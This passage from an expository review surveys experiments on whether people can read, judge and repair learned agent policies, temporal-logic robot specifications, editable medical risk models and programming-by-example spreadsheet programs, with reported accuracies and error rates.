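In Optional Collaboration, the editing group's best scores over the four rounds were significantly higher than those of people with fixed trees. The editing and self-training groups both improved significantly from the first round to the last. The groups with fixed partners didn't, so practice at the game is unlikely to explain the improvement.

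Comparing people's best rounds favors a group whose partner keeps changing, because more variation tends to produce a higher maximum. But the editing group also did better than the visible-tree group in the final round alone. For that round, Paleja and colleagues report no significant difference between the editing and hidden-tree groups, even though the hidden-tree and visible-tree groups played with the same policy. Editing seems to help, but with ten people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

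The tree in this kitchen was also weak, scoring about 171 in simulation compared with 295 for the neural network. Two simple handwritten agents scored 306 when each cooked alone and 408 when they shared ingredients, and none of the five groups came near 408. A poor policy is easier to improve than a good one, since almost any sensible rule will help.

Participants could also write much of the policy themselves, because the tree started with three leaves and could have up to sixteen. Paleja and colleagues describe editing as creating a new tree structure. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from programming a partner, which is useful but differs from finding and fixing a fault in what the agent had learned.

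In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly over the four rounds. The editing group's scores fell after the first round and then recovered. Paleja and colleagues compare this to human teams, which often do worse while their members get used to one another. A simpler explanation is that people's early edits made the agent worse. Either way, a working system may perform worse for a while when an operator edits it, and four rounds were too few to show how long that would last.

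### The network and the visible tree

The neural network was the stronger partner overall. In Forced Coordination, the network group did significantly better than all four tree groups, including the editing group. In Optional Collaboration, it did better than the three groups who couldn't edit their tree, but its lead over the editing group wasn't significant. Most people in the editing group didn't beat the network group's best score in Forced Coordination, but several did in the later rounds, so a good editor could more than make up for a weak starting tree.

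Part of the network's advantage came from its training. Before any participant used them, the network scored 403 in simulations of Forced Coordination and the tree scored 315. Trees don't always start out so much weaker, since the scheduling programs described earlier outperformed their network. But an organization that can only get a weak editable policy would need its operators to make up the difference.

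People who could look at their partner's policy tree between rounds did not score measurably higher than people who played with the same policy hidden. With ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Trees with two or three leaves may also contain little that a player can't learn from watching. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that reading a policy helps much by itself. In Optional Collaboration, being able to change the policy helped.

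People liked being able to edit. In that kitchen, the editing group rated their teamwork as more fluent than the self-training and hidden-tree groups did. Their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the network group, even though that group's partner scored higher.

### Who benefited from the editor

Participants who were more familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration and scored higher in its final round. Experience with video games made no significant difference. The first finding matters for operators because a nurse or machinist may know the job thoroughly but never have seen a decision tree.

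Opinions of the editor also varied widely. Its average usability score was 58.25, with a standard deviation of 27.61. Some people rated it above 75, which Paleja and colleagues consider good, and others below 35, which they consider poor. This variation matters because a workplace would need most of its operators to be able to use the tool.

The participants were between 18 and 32 years old, all had some college education, and most were in engineering. Other groups might find the editor harder to use. But the participants had only a short tutorial in Overcooked, while an experienced operator would know the task far better and might have clearer ideas about what to change. We can't tell from this experiment which difference matters more.

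Paleja and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to tell an agent what to do in ordinary language than with a tree editor. The 2026 Overcooked system described earlier went further and used a language model to find and repair the faulty rules. An operator using such a system would have to judge repairs made by other people or a machine instead of making them, which requires a different skill.

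### Why readability ratings don't measure fault-finding

Kohler and colleagues surveyed 19 machine learning practitioners, who gave the highest ratings for trust to the Pong program produced by INTERPRETER. On the survey form, trust meant being able to check that the policy "selects the correct action for the correct reasons". But the program sometimes chose its action for the wrong reason, because it still contained the test on the opponent's paddle, which Kohler and colleagues replace later in the same paper.

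The respondents were only asked to give ratings, so they didn't necessarily fail at anything. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height in that one line wouldn't change the program's length, structure or readability, so there is no reason to expect its readability ratings to change. A measure of fault-finding has to give different results for the faulty program and the repaired one.

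The comparison also favored INTERPRETER's program. Respondents saw it last, after a set of polynomial equations, a very long list of numerical conditions and nine weighted logic rules. The form showed its actions as UP and DOWN, although the original program uses RIGHT and LEFT. The long list of conditions kept LEFT and RIGHT, with a note on which way each moved the paddle. The form also asked respondents for their names, which may have made some of them reluctant to give low ratings.

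None of this makes it likely that the equations were really easier to read. The short Python program is surely clearer than the alternatives, and people must be able to read a program to correct it. But the survey measured how clear experts found the program after a quick look. Kohler and colleagues call for tests with people outside machine learning.

### Doctors editing a risk model

Domain experts have played a larger part in editing models that predict something instead of controlling an agent. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built a tool called GAM Changer for editing *generalized additive models*. Such a model adds up separate contributions, one for each fact about a patient:

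risk score = starting value + f₁(age) + f₂(temperature) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

Each f is a curve that the model learned from data. The tool draws the curves, and the user can select part of one and flatten it, smooth it or drag it up or down. Because the model adds the contributions, changing the temperature curve doesn't change the age curve. An edit near the top of a decision tree affects much more of the model.

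Two physicians on the research team used the tool. One worked on a model that uses data from 26,564 patients to predict which children need treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician removed a peak at about 96 °F from the curve for body temperature, knowing of no reason why a child at 96 °F would be in more danger than one at 95 °F. The curve also dipped between 103 and 104 °F, possibly because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine would work. The physician flattened the dip so that the model wouldn't make these children look healthier than they were.

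Medical knowledge also helped the physician avoid a bad edit that someone who knew only the software could easily have made. The curve of predicted risk wobbled at above-normal breathing rates, and replacing that part with a straight line would have been the simplest fix. But the line would have erased a flat stretch that made sense, because many children with asthma or a mild lung infection breathe fast and don't need treatment for sepsis. The physician chose a gentler tool that removed the wobbles and kept the flat stretch.

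The other model predicts whether a patient will die of pneumonia. It had learned that asthma lowers the risk, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients sooner and more intensively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, asthmatic patients might miss the care that had kept them alive, so the team removed the effect of asthma. The model also gave patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger, and the team raised the risk curve at those ages.

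The second of these repairs lowered the model's measured accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the team's sample, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two more of them. Anyone following the score, as the Karel participants did, would have undone the edit. The team kept it because very few patients were that old, and because the physicians thought it worse to deny care to someone who needed it than to overestimate a risk.

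This is close to what supporters of editable programs have in mind. Someone who knew the task saw that a learned rule was dangerous and changed it, although the score gave no reason to. They could do this because the curves showed quantities that doctors use every day, unlike the fertilizer program's test on "nitrogen minus days since planting".

The physicians had a lot of help, though. The one who edited the sepsis model had also trained it, and edited it on a video call with three other researchers. For the pneumonia model, a machine learning researcher operated the tool after discussing each change with a physician. The study had no independent way to check whether the edits were right. Wang and colleagues say that further research would be needed to establish how age and asthma affect the risk, and that they planned to follow the edited sepsis model's performance in a large hospital.

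### When experts disagree about a fault

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts whether people will repay a loan. All seven used additive models at work. They received a list of suggested edits and could also make their own. On average, they rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use and 7 out of 7 for enjoyment, but they disagreed about what needed fixing.

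For example, the model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little debt. One suggested edit was to raise their score. Five of the seven participants thought the pattern made sense, because people with no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five raised the score anyway, one because they wanted the relationship to run in a single direction and the other because they didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another participant was uncomfortable with the change and would have asked finance experts first. Another kept the pattern and only smoothed out small bumps.

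These participants disagreed about what the model ought to do, so reading the curve more carefully couldn't settle the matter. One worried that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". Two competent operators might likewise edit the same rule in opposite directions, each believing they were correcting it. Fault-finding experiments usually avoid such disagreement by planting faults that everyone would recognize as wrong, so they may make correction look more clear-cut than it is.

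### Explaining a correction to the system

Research on ordinary users correcting what a computer has learned is older than most work on programmatic policies. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Explanatory Debugging* that the rules handwriting recognizers and desktop organizers learn from a particular user amount to a program, which often only that user can debug.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) later built and tested a prototype that explains how it reached each prediction and has the user explain any correction back to it. In their study, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, participants' understanding of the system increased by 52%, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a traditional learning system.

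Unlike the Karel experiment, this one compared the new approach with an alternative, so it is better evidence that explanations help people make corrections. However, "up to twice" describes the best case, and the system made predictions instead of acting. Users can often spot a wrong prediction immediately, but an agent's mistake may only become apparent many steps later, as when a cook picks up the wrong ingredient and the soup is late a minute afterwards. The user then has to work out which of many decisions caused the problem before an explanation of any single decision is useful.

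### Hidden faults, no score and no programming experience

The Karel and Overcooked participants all started with policies that visibly had room for improvement. Neither experiment gave people a policy like the 31-node Pong tree, which did well in ordinary use but failed in a rare situation that only a mathematical checker revealed. The Karel participants' screen would have shown a perfect score for such a program, so they would have had no reason to change it.

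Neither experiment included policies that needed no repair, so they can't show how often people would "fix" something that already worked. The Karel participants could undo a harmful edit as soon as their score dropped. An operator without a score might not learn about the harm until a situation it affected came up at work, and by then might not connect it with the edit.

Neither experiment reported separate results for people who can't program. All the Karel participants could program. The Overcooked editor required no code, but its users were mostly engineering students, and those who already knew decision trees improved the most. The physicians were closer to the domain experts supporters have in mind, but they worked alongside machine learning researchers. A more relevant test would give machinists or nurses a mix of sound and faulty programs for their own equipment, with no score on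 the screen, and count both the faults they found and the sound rules they broke.

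## Can people tell by reading that a robot's rules are unsafe?

Two experiments come close to that test. Participants saw a mix of sound and faulty rules for a simulated robot, with no score on the screen, and were asked which rules were safe. They were members of the public and logic specialists, not machinists or nurses. They made many mistakes even though they only had to judge the rules, not repair them.

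### Rules with "always" and "eventually"

The rules were written in *temporal logic*, a notation for stating what must happen over time. "Always" means a condition holds at every moment of some period, and "eventually" means it holds at least once. *Signal temporal logic* (STL) lets the writer put time limits on both.

Suppose a robot plays a 30-step game of capture the flag on a grid. It starts in its home area, and it wins if it fetches the flag and brings it home without going next to a red player. Someone gives it this rule:

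eventually[0,10] (the robot is at the flag) AND always[0,30] (the robot is not next to a red player)

In other words, the robot must reach the flag within ten steps and avoid red throughout. A rule like this is a *specification*. It limits which routes are allowed but, unlike a policy, doesn't pick each move. Planning software can choose any route that satisfies it. One such route takes the robot to the flag in six steps, well away from red, and leaves it there for the other 24. The robot obeys the rule but loses the game because the rule doesn't require it to go home.

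The obvious repair is to add "eventually[0,30] (the robot is home)". But the robot starts at home, so it satisfies the new condition at step 0 and can still stay at the flag. The repair has to put one "eventually" inside another:

eventually[0,10] (the robot is at the flag AND eventually[0,20] (the robot is home))

The inner period begins when the robot is at the flag, so the robot now has to come home afterwards.

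Engineers no longer have to write such formulas by hand. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) lists systems that accept structured English or drawings, translate ordinary language, or learn a formula from examples of good and bad behavior. But somebody still has to check the result. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot planner that works from translated instructions and guarantees only that its plan is correct for the translation. If the translation left out the trip home, the robot would carry out the wrong task and the guarantee would still hold. Inspecting the translation is supposed to catch such errors.

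### Sixty-two people judge the rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested whether people can tell by reading that a robot's rules are unsafe. They recruited 62 adults, mostly from a pool of public volunteers, and also wrote to research groups that specialize in formal logic. Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with the field. Everyone learned the notation and the rules of a capture-the-flag game, then answered practice questions with feedback.

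Each participant judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from 60. For each one, they saw a starting position and chose one of three answers:

- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and loses.

The red players never moved. Participants earned $0.67 for each correct answer and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would score about 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

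People did much better on valid specifications than on dangerous ones. Siu and colleagues found that people gave more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications (Cohen's *d* = 0.82), but more wrong answers than right ones, by an even larger margin, on specifications that allowed a loss (*d* = −1.12). Cohen's *d* compares the size of a difference with how much people vary, and 0.8 is large by convention.

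Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether it is or not. They suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. For the flag rule above, readers can easily picture the robot fetching the flag and coming home, as a sensible player would. To judge the rule correctly, they also have to think of ways the robot could obey it while doing something pointless.

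These figures don't show how often people caught dangerous specifications, though. Someone who rejected one because they thought no plan could satisfy it was marked wrong, but their rejection would still have kept the robot from using it. People therefore probably accepted dangerous specifications somewhat less often than the share of wrong answers suggests.

### Plain English and expertise

Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between specifications shown as formulas, indented English text and decision trees, so the symbols in the formulas don't seem to explain their mistakes. They preferred the English text, which suggests that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them find faults. Longer and more deeply nested specifications weren't significantly harder either, although all were fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

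The result for decision trees is the most relevant here because many programmatic policies are trees. However, the trees in that result set out conditions on a whole plan, while a policy tree chooses the next action, so reading one is a different task from reading the other.

People familiar with formal logic scored slightly better (the correlation was 0.28). They were also very confident, about equally so when right and when wrong. Everyone else was slightly more confident in their correct answers, but the difference was too small to be useful. A supervisor therefore couldn't pick out the bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they were.

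Siu and colleagues warn against applying their percentages directly to real workplaces. Their participants were new to the task and did not know how often specifications tended to be faulty, while an operator would have some experience with the system. That experience could help, but an operator who has seen fifty sound rules in a row might also be more willing to approve the next one. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

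### Making people show their work

If people approve a rule after imagining one good plan, having to draw several might help them judge it better. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up from the same laboratory. In their simpler game, a robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a motionless red player. Fifty-five people each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid.

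A control group just gave an answer, while the others first had to draw routes on the grid. To call a specification valid, they had to draw three routes that satisfied it and won, and to call it invalid, they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. For one of these groups, software checked that each route satisfied the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
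| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

The three groups' accuracy didn't differ significantly, even though drawing routes roughly doubled the time taken. All three beat the 50% expected from guessing. Their scores were higher than the 45% in the first experiment, but guessing would also have scored higher this time because there were only two possible answers.

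The routes people drew help to explain why drawing them didn't help more. Without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy, which means many people had misread it. But when a specification was dangerous, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but they had found safe routes and missed the unsafe one it also allowed.

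Finding three good routes doesn't rule out a bad one, and one bad route is enough to make the rules unsafe. One participant seems to have understood this, and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest testing people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, and having software show reviewers borderline cases.

The follow-up didn't reproduce the bias toward approval. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on how often people judged it correctly. For the groups who drew routes, approval took more work than rejection, which may have offset the bias, but this can't explain the control group's result. The low accuracy therefore seems better established than the bias.

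### Mistakes by trained readers

More training might solve the problem, and other researchers have studied people who had it. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and nobody in the audience pointed it out, though some of them knew the logic.

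They then surveyed students on a logic course and 29 researchers who had used *linear temporal logic* (LTL), a version without numerical time limits. When translating formulas into English, the students got about 23% of their answers wrong and the researchers 15%. Writing a formula from an English sentence was harder, with error rates of 47% and 28%.

Many of the mistakes involved simple words such as "always" and "until". In LTL, a condition with no "always" in front of it applies only to the first moment, so "The robot is not next to a red player" lets the robot walk into one at the second step. Leaving out "always" was the most common error when people wrote rules, and people reading rules often assumed an "always" that wasn't there. A rule that the robot holds a cup until someone takes it requires someone to take it eventually, but many students thought the robot could hold it forever.

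The smart-home participants who misread "IF brightness goes below level 3" made a similar mistake. In both cases people recognized every word but were wrong about when the rule applied. Translating symbols into English doesn't prevent this mistake and may even encourage it, because people read English words with their everyday meanings.

A later study repeated and extended these surveys. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected more than 3,000 answers in five surveys of four groups. One group, a class of beginners, took part both before and after a lecture on the logic. In the easiest task, people saw a single *trace*, a record of what happened at each step, and decided whether it satisfied a formula. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

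| Group | Checking one trace | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students on a specialist course, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students on a specialist course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Researchers linked to a temporal logic symposium | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Class of beginners, with only a textbook | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| The same class, after a lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The surveys asked partly different questions, so the rows are only roughly comparable, but the order of difficulty is the same in every row. People are fairly good at saying whether a particular run obeys a rule, worse at saying what the rule means in general, and worst at writing it. Even the specialist groups got at least a fifth of their written formulas wrong.

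### How often do researchers test claims of readability?

Researchers who call their rules readable have rarely checked whether other people can understand them, which is surprising given these results. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent, and found 25 that claimed people could understand their specifications. Three supported the claim with research from the social sciences, but none of the 25 had tested it on anyone other than the authors.

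Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) made a similar check on a much larger scale in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of these (0.7% of the total) reported a study with people.

That percentage is almost certainly too low, because the search missed any paper that tested people but had none of the chosen phrases in its title or abstract. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which had tested with users, and a review of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, eight of which had. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analyzed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh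 and colleagues found. A better estimate is that a minority of papers test their claims with users, perhaps a fifth or a third in the better-studied areas.

The quality of the tests is a separate problem. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the 607 studies were not reproducible and did not discuss their limitations. Suh and colleagues noticed that many researchers asked people little more than whether they found an explanation understandable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative. The Pong survey described earlier had some of the same weaknesses. Measuring a program's size or running time doesn't involve testing people at all.

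### A visible formula and its mistakes

It is hard to judge whether a rule is safe by reading it, and seeing the rule may not help operators supervise its decisions. In the Overcooked experiment, seeing the partner's tree made no measurable difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that seeing how a model works can make people worse at catching its large mistakes.

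In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple formula. In its shortest version, it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed starting amount. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone judged the same apartments, which the researchers chose so that all versions of the formula almost always gave the same predictions. Any difference between the groups therefore had to come from how the model was presented.

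Most apartments were ordinary, but one had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced it far too high because it added value for every bathroom, whether or not anyone would want a third. People who could see the formula were in a good position to notice this, but in the first experiment they stayed closer to its price than people who couldn't see it. The second experiment used lower prices, in case New York's had confused people, and found the same result.

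People who saw the short version of the formula were better at predicting the model's output, so they understood the formula in the sense of simulatability. But they didn't use that understanding to catch the mistake.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen or written down. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who could see the formula worked out the model's high prediction accurately and may have anchored on it.

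In the third experiment, people priced every apartment themselves before they learned that there was a model, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a disadvantage. The fourth experiment didn't ask people to guess the model's prediction, and the disadvantage returned, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. But when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse.

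This fits the idea that the formula drew attention away from the apartment, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. People may trust a calculation more when they can follow it, as the researchers suggested before the first experiment, and a warning about the apartment would weaken that trust too. Either way, asking operators for their own judgment first and flagging unusual situations are easy remedies.

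The experiments tested one kind of model on members of the public, and the researchers say that decision trees or domain experts might give different results. An estate agent, for example, would probably have noticed the three bathrooms. The researchers also point out that seeing the formula helped them design the test apartment, because they noticed the large payment per bathroom and realized where it would go wrong. So reading a model can help people who are looking for its weak points, even if the same information hinders someone judging one case after another. This favors having operators review the program in a separate session over displaying it on the control screen.

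### Running the program instead of reading it

Supporters of programmatic policies have a good reply to the temporal logic experiments. A specification permits many plans, and the reader has to consider all of them, whereas an if-then policy without randomness chooses one action in each situation. To find out what a heating program would do on a cold night with the window shut, a reader can enter those conditions, run the program and trace which rule fired.

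The evidence supports part of this reply. In the 2024 surveys, people were much better at checking one trace than at describing a formula. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) also reports encouraging results with a tool that lets people search for video clips of an agent's behavior. Users fill in menus to request, for example, clips in which a simulated car starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4 and stays behind another car throughout. The tool translates the request into temporal logic and finds matching clips.

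After about ten minutes of training, members of the public matched requests to descriptions or clips with around 90% accuracy on four of six multiple-choice questions. In a second study, people with some knowledge of AI who used the tool to look for an agent's faults did better than people who saw a fixed selection of clips. But members of the public most often ignored the part of the request that applied to the whole clip, such as staying behind another car. This is the "always" part again, which safety rules depend on.

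Someone who tests a program by running it must also choose which situations to try. A capture-the-flag game on a 10-by-10 grid, with one robot and two identical red players that don't move, has 485,100 possible starting positions. If the robot's policy loses from 1% of them, someone who watches 20 runs from random positions has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no loss. They would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The 31-node Pong tree had this kind of fault, and it played perfectly in its test games.

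Like an operator testing a program, Hurley and colleagues' participants could try out routes and get feedback on them. They still approved dangerous rules after finding routes that worked. The operator has less to do, because the program produces its own routes while the participants had to invent each one. But the operator still chooses which situations to test, and may choose ones where the program is likely to do well.

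The reply therefore works best after something has gone wrong. The family with the cold bedrooms can recreate the 3 a.m. conditions, find the rule responsible and check that the repair helps. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a reader could also catch a fault before the program runs, but that requires thinking about every situation at once, much as checking a specification does. So the temporal logic experiments count against their suggestion, but not against repairing a fault after it appears.

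A computer can run all 485,100 games, or prove something about them, as Bastani and colleagues did for Pong. But outside a game, the operator would first have to write down what counts as a failure, and writing was the task people did worst in every group Greenman and colleagues surveyed.

Newer tools are meant to spare people from writing formulas. With the method in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), the user labels sample runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and the software discards every candidate formula that disagrees with a label. Judging runs is the task people are best at, but they still have to recognize the bad ones, and the software has to show them the right runs. If none of the samples has the robot waiting beside the flag until the game ends, the user has no chance to object to that behavior.

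## Why do users of programming-by-example tools accept wrong programs?

People who label sample runs can only object to behavior that appears in the samples. Spreadsheet users have the same problem with programming by example (PBE). The best-known PBE tool is FlashFill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. It fills in a column from a few examples, and the user looks at the results to decide whether to keep them.

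A wrong program can pass that check for at least three reasons. It may give the right result for every row the user has and fail only on data that arrives later. It may get a row wrong that nobody checks. Or the mistake may be obvious in the code, but nobody reads the code. Each needs a different remedy, and the evidence for them varies in strength.

### From one example to many programs

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes the method behind FlashFill, which uses a domain-specific language for handling text. Programs in this language can copy part of the input, insert fixed text, repeat a step, and treat different kinds of input differently. They can find the start and end of the part to copy by counting characters ("the fifth character") or by looking for a pattern ("just after the last space").

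Suppose someone has a list of names and types "A. Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". The computer then does the following:

1. Cut the output into pieces in every possible way. "A. Lovelace" could be a single piece, or it could be "A", then a period and a space, then "Lovelace".
2. For each piece, find every way to produce it. "Lovelace" could be the last word of the input, the second word, or fixed text that has nothing to do with the input.
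3. Do the same for any other examples, and keep the programs that fit all of them. If no single rule fits, sort the examples into groups and look for a condition that tells the groups apart.
4. Rank the remaining programs and run the top one on the other rows.

The set of programs can be enormous, but the computer doesn't have to list them one by one. Any way of producing "A" can be combined with any way of producing "Lovelace", so the computer stores the options for each piece of the output separately. If three pieces have 100 options each, 300 entries describe a million programs.

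These four programs fit the first example. They all start with the first letter, a period and a space, but find the surname differently.

| Rule for the surname | Ada Lovelace | Barbara Liskov | Grace Brewster Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | A. Lovelace | B. Liskov | G. Hopper |
| Second word | A. Lovelace | B. Liskov | G. Brewster |
| Everything after the first space | A. Lovelace | B. Liskov | G. Brewster Hopper |
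| Everything from the fifth character on | A. Lovelace | B. ara Liskov | G. e Brewster Hopper |

Giving "B. Liskov" as a second example rules out the program that counts characters, but the other three still fit. They differ only on names like Grace Brewster Hopper. Until the user gives an example of that kind, the computer chooses among them by their ranking, which may not pick the one the user wants.

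Simpler programs rank higher, meaning those that have fewer pieces, use patterns instead of character counts, and copy text from the input instead of inserting fixed text. The program that counts characters is therefore far down the list. Gulwani admits that some of these preferences are subjective, though they have worked well. But they apply to programs in general and don't show whether this user wants to keep middle names.

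Even "last word" is wrong for some names, such as Gulwani's examples "Bill Gates, Sr." and "Ken McMillan, II", whose last words are "Sr." and "II". The program that handles them takes the word before the comma if there is one, and otherwise the last word. A user who never gives an example with a comma has no reason to expect the tool to produce that program.

Gulwani tried the method on more than 100 problems, many from online help forums, and none needed more than four rounds of examples. Most needed only one if the user began with an example of each format in the data. The search is impressive, but these results depend on the user knowing all the formats or noticing when one comes out wrong.

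### When every row looks right

One of Gulwani's colleagues, Ben Zorn, wanted to know how many visits a website's "pictures" directory had received. He had a list of web addresses with the number of visits to each. In his examples, the output was the number of visits if the address contained "pictures" and 0 otherwise. The tool filled in the column correctly.

But the learned program counted slashes instead of looking for "pictures". It copied the number of visits whenever the address had at least six. In Zorn's list, the addresses with six slashes happened to be exactly the ones in the "pictures" directory. A photograph saved directly in that directory, with no subfolder, would have five slashes and count as 0. A research paper in a subfolder of the "pubs" directory would have six, so its visits would go into the total.

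This did no harm, because Zorn only wanted a total for the list he had. Gulwani argues that a spreadsheet tool doesn't need to find the one true program, because programs that agree on every row in the sheet are equally good for that sheet. This is reasonable for a one-off job, but less so if someone saves the program and runs it on next week's visits. It doesn't work for an agent's policy, which has to act in situations that haven't come up yet. The Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle had the same kind of fault, because the paddle and the ball moved together in ordinary play.

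Nobody could have caught the slash-counting rule by checking the results, so a user who accepts such a program isn't necessarily careless. To catch the error, they would have to read the code or think of an example where the rule they want and the one they got give different results.

People find it hard to think of such examples. *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example* (Lee, 2017) reports an online study that was also published as *Towards Understanding Human Mistakes of Programming by Example* (Lee, Dugan and Bederson, 2017). Participants were given a task description and one example, and had to add examples and intermediate steps until the computer found exactly one program for each step. They saw messages, such as how many programs fit the examples, but never the programs themselves.

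One task was to remove the numbers divisible by 4 from a list. The starting example turned 1, 4, 5 into 1, 5. Removing all even numbers would give the same result, so the user needed to add a number like 2, which is even but not divisible by 4. Eight of the 30 participants needed several attempts at this, and three of the eight gave up. A sorting task caused similar trouble. Its starting example turned 1, −1 into −1, 1, which reversing the list would also do.

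These participants knew from an on-screen message that more than one program fit their examples, yet they still had trouble finding an example that would resolve the ambiguity. Someone who sees only a neatly filled column has less reason to look for one.

### Other mistakes in giving examples

Lee sorted the participants' mistakes into seven types. The last column shows how many mistakes remained when the participant gave up on the task.

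| Mistake | Times found | Never fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out a necessary intermediate step | 92 | 30 |
| Giving examples that fit several programs | 29 | 11 |
| Giving inconsistent values or a format the tool can't use | 28 | 8 |
| Adding an unnecessary step | 15 | 5 |
| Writing a formula where the tool needs an example | 11 | 7 |
| Teaching steps that add up to the wrong program | 3 | 2 |
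| Leaving a case empty | 2 | 0 |

Lee gives a total of 246 mistakes, but these counts add up to 180, so the proportions are only approximate.

Most of the mistakes stopped the computer from finding a program, so the participants could tell that something was wrong. Only the 32 mistakes in the second and sixth rows are of a kind that could lead someone to accept a wrong program. The study is therefore better evidence that PBE is hard to learn than that its users accept wrong programs. Jayagopal, Lubin and Chasins (2022) also focused on learning when they watched novice programmers use program-synthesis tools for the first time.

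The 30 participants who finished were probably more persistent than most users. Of the 161 people who started, 137 completed the tutorials, and 107 of those dropped out during the main tasks. Among the finishers, those who received specific advice about their mistakes solved 88% of the main tasks, compared with 45% for those who were told only how many programs fit. But Lee had no records of why the others left, and the advice may have affected who stayed. In a later experiment with 133 people, which did record the dropouts, feedback messages made no significant difference to completion or success rates.

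### When the wrong row is out of sight

Now suppose that the list has 1,000 names, 2% of them include a middle name, and the program takes the second word. Twenty rows are wrong. If the user checks 20 rows at random, the chance of seeing no mistake is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so about two users in three would approve the column. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake, they would need to check about 150 rows.

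Users' checks are often worse at catching errors than checks of randomly chosen rows, because people tend to look at whatever is on the screen. If the entries with middle names came from another office and someone pasted them in at the bottom, checking the top 20 rows would miss the problem.

Le, Raza and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interactive Program Synthesis* that users can check the results by eye in a small spreadsheet, but that this becomes difficult or impossible in a large one. They quote John Walkenbach, a writer of popular Excel textbooks, who expected many FlashFill users to "look at a few 'flash filled' cells, and just assume that it worked". Walkenbach made this prediction after some preliminary tests and did not measure what users do.

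*Why PBD Systems Fail* (Lau, 2008) draws on user studies and informal feedback, though the tools it covers learn from demonstrations. One of them, CoScripter, recorded what someone did on a website and could repeat it later. If CoScripter misinterpreted a step in the middle, the remaining steps usually went wrong too, but it still reported that it had completed the script. Lau found that few users watched closely enough to notice, but gives no figures for how often this happened.

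People use automation to save effort, so they don't watch it. Someone who checks all 1,000 names has saved very little. A better remedy is for the computer to pick out the rows that need attention, which it can do because it still has the other programs that fit the examples.

Gulwani's prototype ran every candidate program on every row and highlighted the cells where their outputs differed. After one example this isn't much use, because a program that types "A. Lovelace" in every row also fits, so almost every row is highlighted. Once the user adds "B. Liskov", the remaining candidates should agree on most two-word names, and the tool will highlight names like Grace Brewster Hopper. The user then has perhaps twenty or thirty rows to check. But the tool won't highlight a row if every candidate makes the same mistake on it.

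### Answering questions or browsing programs

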